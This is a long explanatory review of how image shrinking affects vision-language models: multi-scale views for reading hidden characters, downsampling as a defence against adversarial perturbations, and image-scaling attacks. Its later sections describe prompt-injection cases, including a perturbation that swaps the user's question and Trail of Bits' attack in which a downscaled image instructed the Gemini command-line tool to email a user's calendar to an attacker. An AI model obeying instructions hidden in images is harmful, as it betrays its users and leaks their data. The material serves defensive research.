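Zoom-out would make the pages in ReadBench unreadable. Shrinking a page to 128 pixels on its long side, the largest size in the SemVink range, would leave its capital letters 1.3 pixels tall, less than a third of the smallest readable size in the eye exam.

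## Can several scales be combined without losing detail?

A service that shrinks every upload enough to reveal hidden words usually makes ordinary print too small to read. Tu and colleagues' Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception (SMSP) avoids this by keeping the original image alongside three blurred and shrunken copies. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on hidden characters from 13.0% to 84.0% and kept the model's scores on ordinary questions within three points of the original scores.

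### How SMSP makes its views

To make a view, the software takes the picture's Fourier transform, removes all frequencies above a cut-off and turns the rest back into pixels. It then shrinks the blurred picture and pastes it onto a white canvas the size of the original.

Two numbers set the strength of a view. The cut-off *λ* is a fraction of the highest frequency the picture can hold, which is 500 cycles for a picture 1,000 pixels wide. The scale *s* is the fraction of the width that remains after shrinking. Tu and colleagues searched for the best pair on the largest hidden characters and again on the smallest, then spaced the other views geometrically between them. For view *i* of *K*,

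*λᵢ* = *λ*₁ × (*λ*_K / *λ*₁)^((*i* − 1) / (*K* − 1)),

and the same rule gives *sᵢ*. With three views, the middle value is the square root of the product of the outer two.

| View | *λ* | Cut-off (cycles per image) | Shortest period kept (pixels) | *s* | Width on the canvas (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.012 | 6 | 167 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Middle | 0.024 | 12 | 82 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Mildest | 0.05 | 25 | 40 | 0.4 | 400 |

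Suppose a 1,000-pixel picture of a winter valley hides a digit 5 that is 600 pixels tall, and the valley's pine trees stand 25 pixels apart. All three filters remove the trees. The mildest keeps rocks and snowdrifts that repeat every 40 pixels or more, and these still break up the digit's outline. The strongest removes them too and leaves 3.6 cycles across the digit, slightly more than the 3 that people seem to rely on to identify a letter. After shrinking, the digit is 60 pixels tall.

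If the digit 5 were only 150 pixels tall, the strongest view would keep 0.9 cycles across it and reduce it to a smudge 15 pixels tall. The mildest view would keep 3.75 cycles and show it 60 pixels tall. The middle view does about the same for a digit 300 pixels tall. Each view therefore suits one size of character, which it shows at nearly the same sharpness and height as the other views show theirs.

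Shrinking removes almost no detail beyond what the filter has already removed, because a picture with 6 cycles across it needs only slightly more than 12 pixels, and the strongest view is 100 pixels wide. In zoom-out, one number controls both the blur and the final size. Shrinking alone to reach a 6-cycle blur would leave a picture 12 pixels wide, with a digit about 7 pixels tall. SMSP can blur that heavily and still keep the digit at a comfortable size for the model.

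The model receives all four images in one prompt, which explains that they are views of the same picture with the same hidden content. The model gives a single answer, so this test is stricter than Chen and Soydaner's, which required only one right answer out of seven.

### The IlluChar pictures

Tu and colleagues built IlluChar from the ten digits, the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters and 170 common Chinese characters. Half of the Chinese characters have at most nine strokes, and half have at least 13. Large characters measure 600 pixels or more on their longer side, medium ones 200 to 500, and small ones at most 150. Some images contain hidden words or short phrases.

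Each character appears on up to eight backgrounds. Three are generated scenes: traditional Chinese buildings, a cyberpunk city and a winter valley. The other five are artificial textures, in which the character differs from its surroundings in stripe width, the base grey of random noise, dot size, maze pattern or the choice of tiny symbols. Several of these differences also change the average brightness, which a low-pass filter keeps, so the textures probably favour methods like SMSP.

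The team removed pictures in which the illusion worked poorly. Judging by the scores, this left only 75 scenes with small characters and 696 with large ones. Artificial textures make up about 70% of the roughly 3,600 pictures and large characters about half, so an overall average mostly reflects pictures of these two kinds.

People scored about 99% on a sample of 100 characters, shown on every background. The six models in the study read between 0% and 9% of the same sample. Some of them do much better on the full set, so the sample probably contained mostly big characters. Nobody has measured how well people read the exact mix that the models faced.

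### Results for six models

| Model | Scenes: original (%) | Scenes: SMSP (%) | Textures: original (%) | Textures: SMSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8 | 77.2 | 16.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4 | 82.4 | 20.0 | 88.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9 | 69.8 | 28.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2 | 56.6 | 25.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 50.2 | 9.3 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 58.6 |

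Accuracy, weighted by the number of pictures, rose by about 71 points for both Qwen models, 58 for GLM-4.5V, 52 for Claude and GPT-5.2, and 49 for Gemini. Claude still missed more than half of the characters in scenes. The ablation experiments all use Qwen3-VL-8B. If the team also chose its filter strengths with that model, those strengths may simply suit Claude and GPT-5.2 less well.

Small models benefit too. Qwen3-VL-2B went from 3.4% to 70.2% on scenes and from 17.5% to 78.2% on textures, whereas zoom-out had made the older Qwen2-VL-2B worse on HC-Bench. A model of that size can evidently use a heavily reduced picture when it is placed on a large canvas beside the original. However, the two tests also used different pictures and model generations, and either difference could explain the contrast.

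As with HC-Bench, every picture hides something, so the scores don't measure false alarms. The prompt also tells the model that something is hidden and names its type, such as a digit or a letter.

### Comparison with fixed filters

Tu and colleagues compared SMSP with two filters whose output replaces the original image instead of accompanying it. The first, from *Illusory VQA* (Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues, 2024), applies a fixed series of blurs and then sharpens the image. The second, from Qu and colleagues, combines a blur with histogram equalisation. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores for large, medium and small characters, and for plain black characters on white.

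| Images sent | Textures: large / medium / small (%) | Scenes: large / medium / small (%) | Plain characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 / 11.4 / 48.7 | 2.4 / 6.4 / 6.7 | 93.2 |
| Blurred and sharpened | 20.9 / 59.1 / 17.1 | 26.0 / 81.9 / 80.0 | 96.7 |
| Blurred and equalised | 42.6 / 66.0 / 1.4 | 41.8 / 42.9 / 6.7 | 69.9 |
| SMSP | 79.1 / 95.4 / 93.0 | 74.0 / 83.7 / 82.7 | 97.3 |

Both fixed filters made small characters on textures much harder to read than in the original images. Blurring with equalisation also made small plain characters harder to read, and the model read only 10% of them. But on scenes, the blur-and-sharpen filter scored within three points of SMSP for small and medium characters, and SMSP's lead came almost entirely from large ones. With GPT-5.2, the filter outscored SMSP on small characters in scenes, 85.3% to 77.3%, although that comparison used only 75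 pictures.

The advantage of combining scales also shrinks when hidden shapes vary less in size. Rostamkhani and colleagues designed each of their pictures of animals, clothing and digits around a single large object, so one well-chosen level of blur can suit it.

| Hidden content | Original (%) | Blurred and sharpened (%) | Blurred and equalised (%) | SMSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 34.0 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 97.5 |
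| Clothing | 8.5 | 50.5 | 29.0 | 51.5 |
| Digits | 22.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Harmful content | 4.3 | 66.8 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

SMSP beat the better of the two filters by about four points or less on everything except digits, and it used four times as many images. In Rostamkhani and colleagues' own tests, their filter helped less with text than with animals. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on hidden animals from 34.9% to 84.0%, but on hidden strings of three to five characters it only cut the word error rate from 90.3% to 76.4%. People reading the same strings without a filter had an error rate of 31.9%.

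### Why one strength fails

To separate the effects of the three views, Tu and colleagues sent Qwen3-VL-8B the original image with one view at a time. The first row below is calculated from their published scores, and they reported the other rows directly.

| Images sent | Large (%) | Medium (%) | Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1.3 | 10.0 | 44.6 |
| Original and strongest view | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
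| Original and middle view | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Original and mildest view | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| Original and all three | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

The strongest view barely helps with small characters, with accuracy at 47.0% compared with 44.6% for the original alone. The mildest view is weak on large characters because it leaves in much of the coarse texture that hides them.

With all three views, accuracy at each size is slightly higher than with the best single view. The two views that don't suit a given character did no measurable harm, unlike the extra views in Liu and colleagues' majority vote, which distracted the model or led it to guess wrong. Presumably a model that sees the views together can tell which are legible, whereas a vote counts legible and illegible views equally.

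Most of the improvement from 13% to 84%, however, comes from using one suitable filter alongside the original, not from combining scales. Averaged over all the pictures, the original with the middle view scores about 68%, against 34% for the blur-and-sharpen filter and 38% for the blur with equalisation. Adding the other two views raises the score by about 16 points.

Combined views also cover only a limited range of letter sizes. By the rule of 3 cycles per letter, a view that keeps 25 cycles can show letters down to about 12% of the picture's width. "New York", with eight characters across the picture, just fits. A 15-character web address spanning the picture would need about 45 cycles, so a moderator looking for hidden addresses would have to add a milder view than any that Tu and colleagues used.

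### What filtering and shrinking each contribute

The team also removed one processing step at a time from all three views.

| Processing | Large (%) | Medium (%) | Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, shrinking and padding | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Shrinking and padding only | 31.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| Filtering only | 42.8 | 88.9 | 91.2 |

For small and medium characters, either step alone works nearly as well as both, but large characters need both. Without the filter, the strongest view is a plain 100-pixel copy, which can hold up to 50 cycles, so most of the texture that the filter would have removed remains.

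It is harder to explain why shrinking large characters helps, because filtering has already removed the texture at full size. In Qwen3-VL, a token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 600-pixel character spans about 19 tokens before shrinking and 2 afterwards. The model may recognise a blurred shape more easily from a few neighbouring tokens than from hundreds. But it reads most sharp, plain large characters at full size, so size alone can't be the obstacle. The experiment removes shrinking and padding together, so it doesn't show whether the white border helps.

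### Ordinary questions

Tu and colleagues then asked ordinary questions from three benchmarks. SimpleVQA tests factual knowledge about pictures, MMStar uses multiple-choice questions chosen because they cannot be answered without the image, and RealWorldQA covers everyday scenes.

| Images sent | SimpleVQA (%) | MMStar (%) | RealWorldQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| Original and three views | 46.5 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
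| Three views only | 5.0 | 25.5 | 44.0 |
| Blurred and sharpened only | 14.5 | 26.5 | 45.5 |
| Blurred and equalised only | 9.5 | 24.0 | 45.5 |

MMStar questions have four options, so a score of 25.5% is about what guessing would give. With only the processed views, the model effectively could not see the details needed to answer those questions, and both fixed filters lowered its score about as much.

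Adding the original image restored almost all of the lost performance. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each benchmark had 200 questions. The three-point drop on MMStar would then be six questions, too few to tell a small real loss from chance. None of the three benchmarks focuses on dense documents, where extra images might do more harm.

Someone who wants a model to find hidden content should therefore add shrunken views to the original rather than replace it. This doesn't work for a defender who shrinks images to remove something, such as crafted pixel changes or a command in tiny letters, because the model would still receive it in the original. Such a defender could still compare the shrunken views with the original, as the detector in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) does when it rejects images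 whose text appears only when they are shrunk.

### Training as an alternative

A model trained to read the original images would not need extra views. Tu and colleagues tried training Qwen3-VL-4B to do this, with two passes through 2,500 IlluChar pictures. On the remaining 1,100 or so, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 22.9%, while SMSP raised the accuracy of the model without this training to 77.9%. The training hardly helped with other hidden content. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 31.5% on animals and rose from 1.0% to 1.5% on harmful content.

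Their conclusion that training alone can't reliably produce this kind of perception goes too far, since Peng and colleagues' training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on real uploads from 26.5 to 88.6. The weak result with Qwen3-VL-4B more likely reflects a short training run on few pictures. SMSP's practical advantage is that it needs no training data, and a user can apply it to a model with private weights.

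### Tokens and running time

Every view fills a canvas of the original size, so each one adds as many tokens as another full image. Adding three views raised the input from 1,023 tokens to 3,912, or 963 tokens per view. The table's token counts for other numbers of views assume the same rate, but its times are measured.

| Views added | Input tokens | Seconds per picture | Time relative to the original |
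|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,023 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2,949 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3,912 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 4,875 | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 5,838 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 6,801 | 2.07 | 1.92 |

Using three views makes the input 3.8 times as long but increases the running time by only a third, probably because a model processes its input tokens in parallel and spends much of its time generating the answer one token at a time. Accuracy improved little beyond three views, so the team chose three.

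Much of the extra input is blank canvas. Without their white borders, the three small pictures would need about 205 tokens in total by the formula that *VTCBench* gives for Qwen3-VL, though a minimum image size could raise that. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes in several scales this way. When the model answers a question, its software repeatedly shrinks the picture to about 71% of its previous width and height, encodes each copy separately and passes all the tokens to the language model. Each copy has half the area of the one before, so the whole series needs less than twice the tokens of the original. NaViL was built for general questions and uses no separate filter, so it shows that a model can take in several scales with a limited number of extra tokens, but not that doing so would reveal hidden text.

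Sending only the view that best suits each image would also reduce the number of tokens. Tu and colleagues suggest training a small network to choose the view, much as the gate in Chen and Soydaner's system weights its views. If software always picked the best of the three views, accuracy would be about 83%, judging by the single-view scores. That is nearly the same as with all three, using roughly half the tokens.

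## Does shrinking remove adversarial perturbations?

An adversarial perturbation is a set of pixel changes crafted to mislead a model. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph of a king penguin that an image classifier labels a chihuahua after such changes. Shrinking an image can weaken a perturbation made for its full size. It probably does much less against an attacker who expects the shrinking, because similar defences have repeatedly failed against attackers who anticipated them.

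### What averaging does to a perturbation

Suppose the changes to neighbouring pixels are independent random noise with a standard deviation of 4 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Averaging *n* pixels divides the standard deviation by √*n*. Shrinking an image fourfold in each dimension with area resampling averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, so the noise falls to a quarter, or 1 step. A sixteenfold reduction averages 256 pixels and cuts the noise to a sixteenth. The picture's broad shapes keep their contrast, so they stand out more clearly from the noise.

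An optimised perturbation need not behave like independent noise. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the change at each pixel and *ρ* is the average correlation between pairs of pixels in a block, the standard deviation of the block's average is

*σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*).

For 16 pixels, a correlation of zero gives the quarter above, and a correlation of only 0.2 gives a half. When every pixel in the block changes by the same amount, *ρ* is 1 and averaging removes none of the perturbation. A checkerboard of equal rises and falls cancels completely.

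Researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change each pixel, often to 8 brightness levels. If every pixel in a block brightens by 8 levels, the averaged pixel that replaces the block does too. Shrinking therefore forces the attacker to use coarser changes, but those changes can still be just as strong.

Shrinking an image also leaves the attacker fewer values to change. A 1,024-pixel square has about 3.1 million colour values, while a 64-pixel copy has 12,288. That is still enough to mislead a model. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, are 32 pixels square and have only 3,072 values, yet Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced the accuracy of two defended classifiers on such images to 0%.

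The resampling kernel also matters. Nearest-neighbour resizing doesn't average pixels, so any change to a pixel it keeps reaches the model at full strength.

### Early defences and attackers who knew about them

Before VLMs were common, researchers tried to protect image classifiers by altering the input. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested five alterations, including JPEG compression and a combination of cropping and rescaling. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Without a defence, the classifier labelled 76% of clean images correctly, and most of the attacks succeeded on nearly every image. With cropping and rescaling, it labelled 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly. This defence took thirty 90-pixel crops from each 224-pixel image, enlarged them to 224 pixels and averaged the predictions. It therefore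 moved and enlarged the perturbation instead of averaging it as downsampling would.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) detected attacks by comparing a classifier's answers on an image with its answers on copies that had been smoothed or had fewer colour levels. They treated a large difference as a sign of attack. On two sets of colour photographs, their system caught 85% of attacked images and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean ones. None of the eleven attack methods took account of the defence, and the team warned that an attacker who knew about it might succeed.

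Xie and colleagues resized each 299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position on a 331-pixel canvas. This lowered four classifiers' accuracy on clean images by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The defence raised accuracy from below 1% to at least 96.9% against two multi-step attacks that did not account for it. It helped less against a simpler attack that made larger changes to the images, raising one classifier's accuracy from 33.0% to 52.4%.

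Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the resizing and prepared for a few of its 12,528 possible outcomes. The strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy. Xie and colleagues thought that preparing for every outcome would be "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to try each one, and reduced the accuracy to 0%. They also reduced accuracy under Guo and colleagues' strongest defence from over 60% to 0%, using the smallest perturbation that Guo's team had considered.

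Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference, including these two. Seven depended on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, and most attacks use it to search for a perturbation. Randomness or an awkward calculation can make the gradient useless, so the search fails even though images that would fool the model still exist. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

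A defence therefore needs an adaptive evaluation, meaning a test against an attacker who knows how it works. Testing only with old attacks measures how well the defence handles images not designed to defeat it, and an attacker needs only one method that works. Keeping the resizing settings secret would add little protection, since software offers only a few common kernels and an attacker can prepare for several sizes.

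Plain downsampling should be easier to overcome than these randomised defences. It is a fixed weighted average, so it does not hide the gradient or add uncertainty. Guo and colleagues expected median filtering, another fixed smoothing step, to be weak because an attacker can take it into account.

A detector that compares a classifier's answers before and after feature squeezing can still miss attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacked images that get the same wrong label both times, so the detector doesn't flag them.

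Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, held up better in the evaluation by Athalye and colleagues, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But it requires retraining the model, which people who shrink images hope to avoid.

### Using several resolutions at once

An attacker might find it harder to fool a model that sees an image at several sizes at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a classifier on this idea. They copied each CIFAR image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, added noise and small random shifts, and enlarged the smaller copies back to 32 pixels. The classifier took the stacked copies as a single input. Its final answer combined predictions from several internal layers, using a rule meant to stop any single prediction from dominating.

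Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and about 48% on the harder CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. These results were close to or above those of the best existing defences. Attacks on their model also tended to produce recognisable features of the wrong class, whereas ordinary perturbations look like noise. They took this as a sign that the model processed images more as people do.

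In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained the classifier with the published code and tested it on 100 images from each set. Each pixel could change by at most 8 steps.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8 | 47.9 |
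| Attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The defence looked much stronger under standard attacks than it was, because its randomness and its rule for combining predictions obscured the gradient. Recognisable perturbations were poor evidence of robustness. The test doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the low-resolution copies.

An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected results. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported higher scores for the versions with adversarial training but did not release those models, and Zhang and colleagues did not test them.

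Averaging may explain why small copies offer limited protection. Each pixel of the 4-pixel copy averages an 8 by 8 block of the original. A change that covers the whole block appears at full strength in all four copies, so an attacker can affect every resolution with one pattern. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that perturbations with structure at several resolutions could mislead large VLMs.

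### Random resizing on vision-language models

An attacker can use a perturbation to change which question a VLM answers. In an example from *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether a photograph shows any cutlery. The perturbed image makes the model respond as if the user had asked it to name an animal in the picture, and the attacker chooses which animal it names.

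Yang and colleagues tested several defences, including Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding. This defence resized each image to a square about 299 to 331 pixels wide, padded it with black and resized it again to the model's usual input size. The other defences in the table are random rotation of up to 15 degrees, JPEG compression, and SmoothVLM, which blacks out a random fifth of the pixels in each of five copies of the image and takes the most common answer. The table gives the average attack success across five models: two versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and BLIVA.

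| Defence | COCO photographs (%) | ImageNet photographs (%) | TextVQA, images with text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 90.3 | 73.9 |
| Random resizing and padding | 16.5 | 29.7 | 26.0 |
| Random rotation | 17.5 | 29.3 | 24.4 |
| JPEG compression | 9.4 | 18.1 | 17.8 |
| SmoothVLM | 0.6 | 1.7 | 6.4 |

Resizing and padding stopped most of the attacks, but between a sixth and a third still worked. Results were similar for perturbations made on a different source model, where average attack success fell from 72.7% to 9.0% on COCO and from 71.5% to 21.2% on ImageNet. Most scores differ in steps of about one percentage point, which suggests roughly 100 images per test, so a small difference between two defences is weak evidence that one is better.

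Rotation worked about as well as resizing and padding, although it doesn't shrink the image. Misaligning the perturbation may therefore explain much of the benefit. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail, worked somewhat better. Heavier downsampling might do the same, but this experiment doesn't test it.

These figures have three limits as evidence for a practical defence. The perturbations were the same with and without each defence, so the results don't show what an attacker could do if they knew which defence was in use. The defence results also don't include accuracy on clean images. A model that resists the attack may still answer the user's question wrongly, especially if the processing has damaged the image. Finally, the five models are old. The defence tests left out the newer Qwen2.5-VL, on which the attack worked less well, with at most 29.4% success on any of the three sets.

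### Comparing answers from altered copies

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) detects adversarial images and tries to recover the right answer. The system makes ten altered copies of an image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring or applying JPEG compression. It then compares the vision encoder's output for the copies with its output for the original. If the outputs are similar enough, the model answers from the original. If not, the model describes every copy, and the system checks whether the descriptions agree. If they differ too much, a separate language model writes a final description from the details that most of them share.

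The team tested three VLMs against three attacks (MF-ii, MixAttack and M-Attack) on 1,000 COCO images. A higher score means the model's caption is closer in meaning to a human-written one. Each cell gives the score without VALD, then with it.

| Model | Clean images | MF-ii | MixAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.722 → 0.723 | 0.268 → 0.716 | 0.440 → 0.701 | 0.360 → 0.673 |
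| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.703 → 0.705 | 0.217 → 0.706 | 0.305 → 0.709 | 0.261 → 0.655 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.723 → 0.723 | 0.534 → 0.711 | 0.565 → 0.704 | 0.484 → 0.689 |

VALD restored most of the lost caption quality without lowering the score on clean images. It wrongly flagged 4.0% to 7.0% of clean images, depending on the model, and missed at most 8.8% of attacked ones. Most of the missed perturbations had barely changed the caption. When one image in twenty was attacked, about 43% of the flagged images were clean. A false alarm mainly adds delay, since an image takes 1.9 seconds if it passes the first check and 22.9 seconds if it goes through every stage.

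VALD also scored higher than FARE, a version of LLaVA with an adversarially trained encoder. FARE scored 0.672 on clean images and 0.517 to 0.586 on attacked ones. But the attacks targeted the models, not VALD's full series of checks, so VALD's lead might shrink against an attacker who planned for those checks.

VALD does not downsample any of its copies. Blur is the closest substitute, since shrinking an image for LLaVA-1.5 also acts as a low-pass filter. When every altered copy was blurred, LLaVA scored 0.718, 0.716 and 0.707 under the three attacks, at least as high as with the mixture of alterations. The strongest blur worked best, and under M-Attack the score rose from 0.600 with a blur 5 pixels wide to 0.707 with one 9 pixels wide.

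Cropping worked well against MF-ii, scoring 0.716, but it scored 0.359 against M-Attack, which was designed to withstand cropping. That is no better than having no defence. An attack designed to withstand blur or shrinking could plausibly defeat those defences too, so Kadvil and colleagues prefer a mixture.

Agreement between copies can be misleading even without an adaptive attacker. One heavily perturbed picture showed two motorcycles, but the model reported three for most of the altered copies, so the final caption also included three.

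Captions of everyday scenes are an easy test of how blur affects a model, because a dog or a snowy bench is recognisable without fine detail. Shrinking images enough to average away most noise may make a model fail questions that depend on fine detail, as happened to Qwen2.5-VL in Res-Bench even without an attack.

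## Can the resizing step be exploited?

In an image-scaling attack, someone prepares an image that looks harmless at full size but turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. The person who approved the original seldom sees the smaller version. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) shows a photograph of a sloth, 3,744 by 6,660 pixels, that becomes a shark when the machine-learning library TensorFlow reduces it to 299 by 299. A second version also contains a boat, which appears only at 224 by 224.

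An adversarial perturbation works by misleading the model, but in an attack on the resizing step the model may make no mistake. It receives a clear picture of a shark after resizing and reports a shark. Making the model more robust therefore doesn't help, and the same attack image works on any model whose software resizes in the same way.

A person may approve an image whose small copy is harmful. People may also share banned content whose small copy looks harmless to an automated filter, and a moderation service that shrinks every upload and checks only the small copy would be exposed to this.

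Researchers first described these attacks in 2017. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports that they caused obvious errors in commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the services hid their resizing settings. In a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, the security researcher Konrad Rieck said that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

### Why a few pixels can decide the result

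Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to resampling kernels that stay narrow while the reduction is large. For a square image, the share of original pixels that affect the small copy is at most

*r* = (*σ* / *β*)²,

where *σ* is the width of the kernel in pixels and *β* is how many times the software reduces the image's width. If *σ* is at least as large as *β*, the kernel covers every pixel.

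Reducing an image from 4,096 pixels across to 224 shrinks it by a factor *β* of about 18.3. Plain bilinear sampling has a kernel 2 pixels wide, so it uses at most (2 / 18.3)², or 1.2%, of the original pixels. The other 98.8% can show anything without changing what the model receives.

| Kernel | Width in pixels | Share of a 4,096-pixel square used at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 0.3% |
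| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | 1.2% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | 4.8% |
| Area | 18.3 | 100% |
| Bilinear in Pillow, which widens with the reduction | 36.6 | 100% |

Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing. Ordinary aliasing produces false stripes by accident, whereas an attacker chooses the false pattern.

The formula also shows why zoom-out needs more care than routine resizing. Claude's native setting shrinks a photo 4,000 pixels wide to 2,212 pixels, a factor of 1.8, so even a narrow bilinear kernel covers every pixel. Shrinking the same photo to 64 pixels is a factor of 62.5, and the same kernel would then use about one pixel in a thousand.

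Quiring and colleagues tested whether 36 people could see the manipulation at full size. When images were to be shrunk by more than a factor of five, participants failed to notice the second picture in most of those made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always noticed it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic modes, because the wider kernels required much heavier changes to the image.

### What area averaging prevents

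Area resampling gives every pixel in a block the same weight, so altering a few pixels barely changes the average. In a 16 by 16 block, turning 4 of the 256 pixels from black to white raises the average by only about 4 levels on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Raising it by 100 levels requires changing at least 39% of the block, which would be easy to see.

Quiring and colleagues also tested attackers who knew that the software used area resampling. These attackers could always produce the downsampled image they wanted, but the target was visible in every full-size image. Most images needed changes to about half their pixels, and the least altered needed changes to 28%. The attack still failed when the original already resembled the target.

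Averaging dilutes the altered pixels without removing them, so the classifier sometimes still mislabelled the resulting image. As an alternative, the team replaced each pixel that a narrow kernel would sample with the median of its neighbours. This restored the original label for at least 99.6% of attacked images and changed almost no labels on clean images.

Antialiasing also spreads the weight over many pixels, and Lohn tested it on 1,000 photographs. Without antialiasing, the classifier InceptionV3 identified the visible picture in 0.2% of attacked images and the hidden one in 86.6%. With antialiasing, it identified the visible picture in 82.1% and the hidden one in 0.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 86.9% to 85.0%, probably because of blurring, and Lohn warns that antialiasing can make resizing large images orders of magnitude slower.

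The attack also depended on the exact size to which the image was resized. VGG16, a classifier that takes 224-pixel images, never identified the hidden pictures in attack images designed to be resized to 299 pixels. But its accuracy on the visible pictures fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because scattered pieces of the hidden pictures remained after resizing.

Some defaults have become safer since 2020, when both teams found TensorFlow and OpenCV vulnerable. According to the PyTorch documentation, its resizing function has applied antialiasing by default in bilinear and bicubic modes since version 0.17. The previous default applied it to images stored in Pillow's format but not to those stored as arrays of numbers, so the same line of code could be safe or unsafe.

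Safe resizing stops an attack without revealing that anyone attempted one. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) developed detectors for services that want to identify attempts. One looks for the regular spacing that altered pixels leave in an image's frequency spectrum, and the other compares the pixels that resizing would sample with their neighbours. Both caught 99% to 100% of images in which the attacker had replaced the whole downsized picture. When the change covered only a small area, the frequency method caught 90% and the pixel method at least 75%. An attacker who knew about the detectors could evade the frequency method, but the pixel method remained effective, so the team recommends using both.

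### Hidden instructions in commercial systems

Early attacks mostly changed the label a model gave an image, but once models could read text and use tools, a hidden picture could contain an instruction. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes successful attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark.

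In the most serious case, a user gave the Gemini command-line tool an ordinary-looking image. The downsampled copy that the model received contained an instruction, and the model followed it by using Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The tool had no preview, so the user never saw the downsampled copy. The tool also didn't ask permission, because the default configuration for connecting Zapier approved every action automatically.

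The theft therefore required two weaknesses, and fixing either might have prevented it. With safe resizing, the instruction would have been visible at full size, and with a confirmation step, the user could have refused to send the email. Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible on these products in 2025 but did not publish success rates. The companies may have changed their software since then.

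The company recommends three protections:

- **Limit the upload size instead of shrinking.** If the service never resizes an image, no second picture exists.
- **Show users what the model receives.** This applies to command-line and programming tools as well as websites. Vertex AI Studio had a preview, but it showed the full-size image.
- **Require confirmation for sensitive actions.** Text in an image should not be able to trigger such an action on its own. Trail of Bits considers this kind of system-wide design the strongest defence.

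An upload limit is simple but inconvenient, since many phone photos are larger than the images services pass to their models. The OpenAI image guide describes a combination of resizing and an upload limit. The service resizes the image for the chosen model and detail setting before it checks the limit, so it still does a lot of resizing at the lower settings.

A preview matters because users can't easily guess when an image will be resized. Anthropic's example is an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are below the 1,568-pixel limit of Claude's standard setting, but the page exceeds the token limit, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1,307. To keep coordinates accurate, Anthropic advises developers to resize images themselves before uploading, so that their copy matches what Claude receives. Developers can show users that same copy as the preview Trail of Bits asks for.

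Trail of Bits advises against relying on whichever resizing algorithm seems least vulnerable. Area resampling performed strongly against the attacks Quiring and colleagues studied, but those attackers had to alter an existing photograph until it shrank to a different picture. An attacker can instead create a scene with an instruction already written in its broad light and dark areas.

### Instructions in the coarse structure

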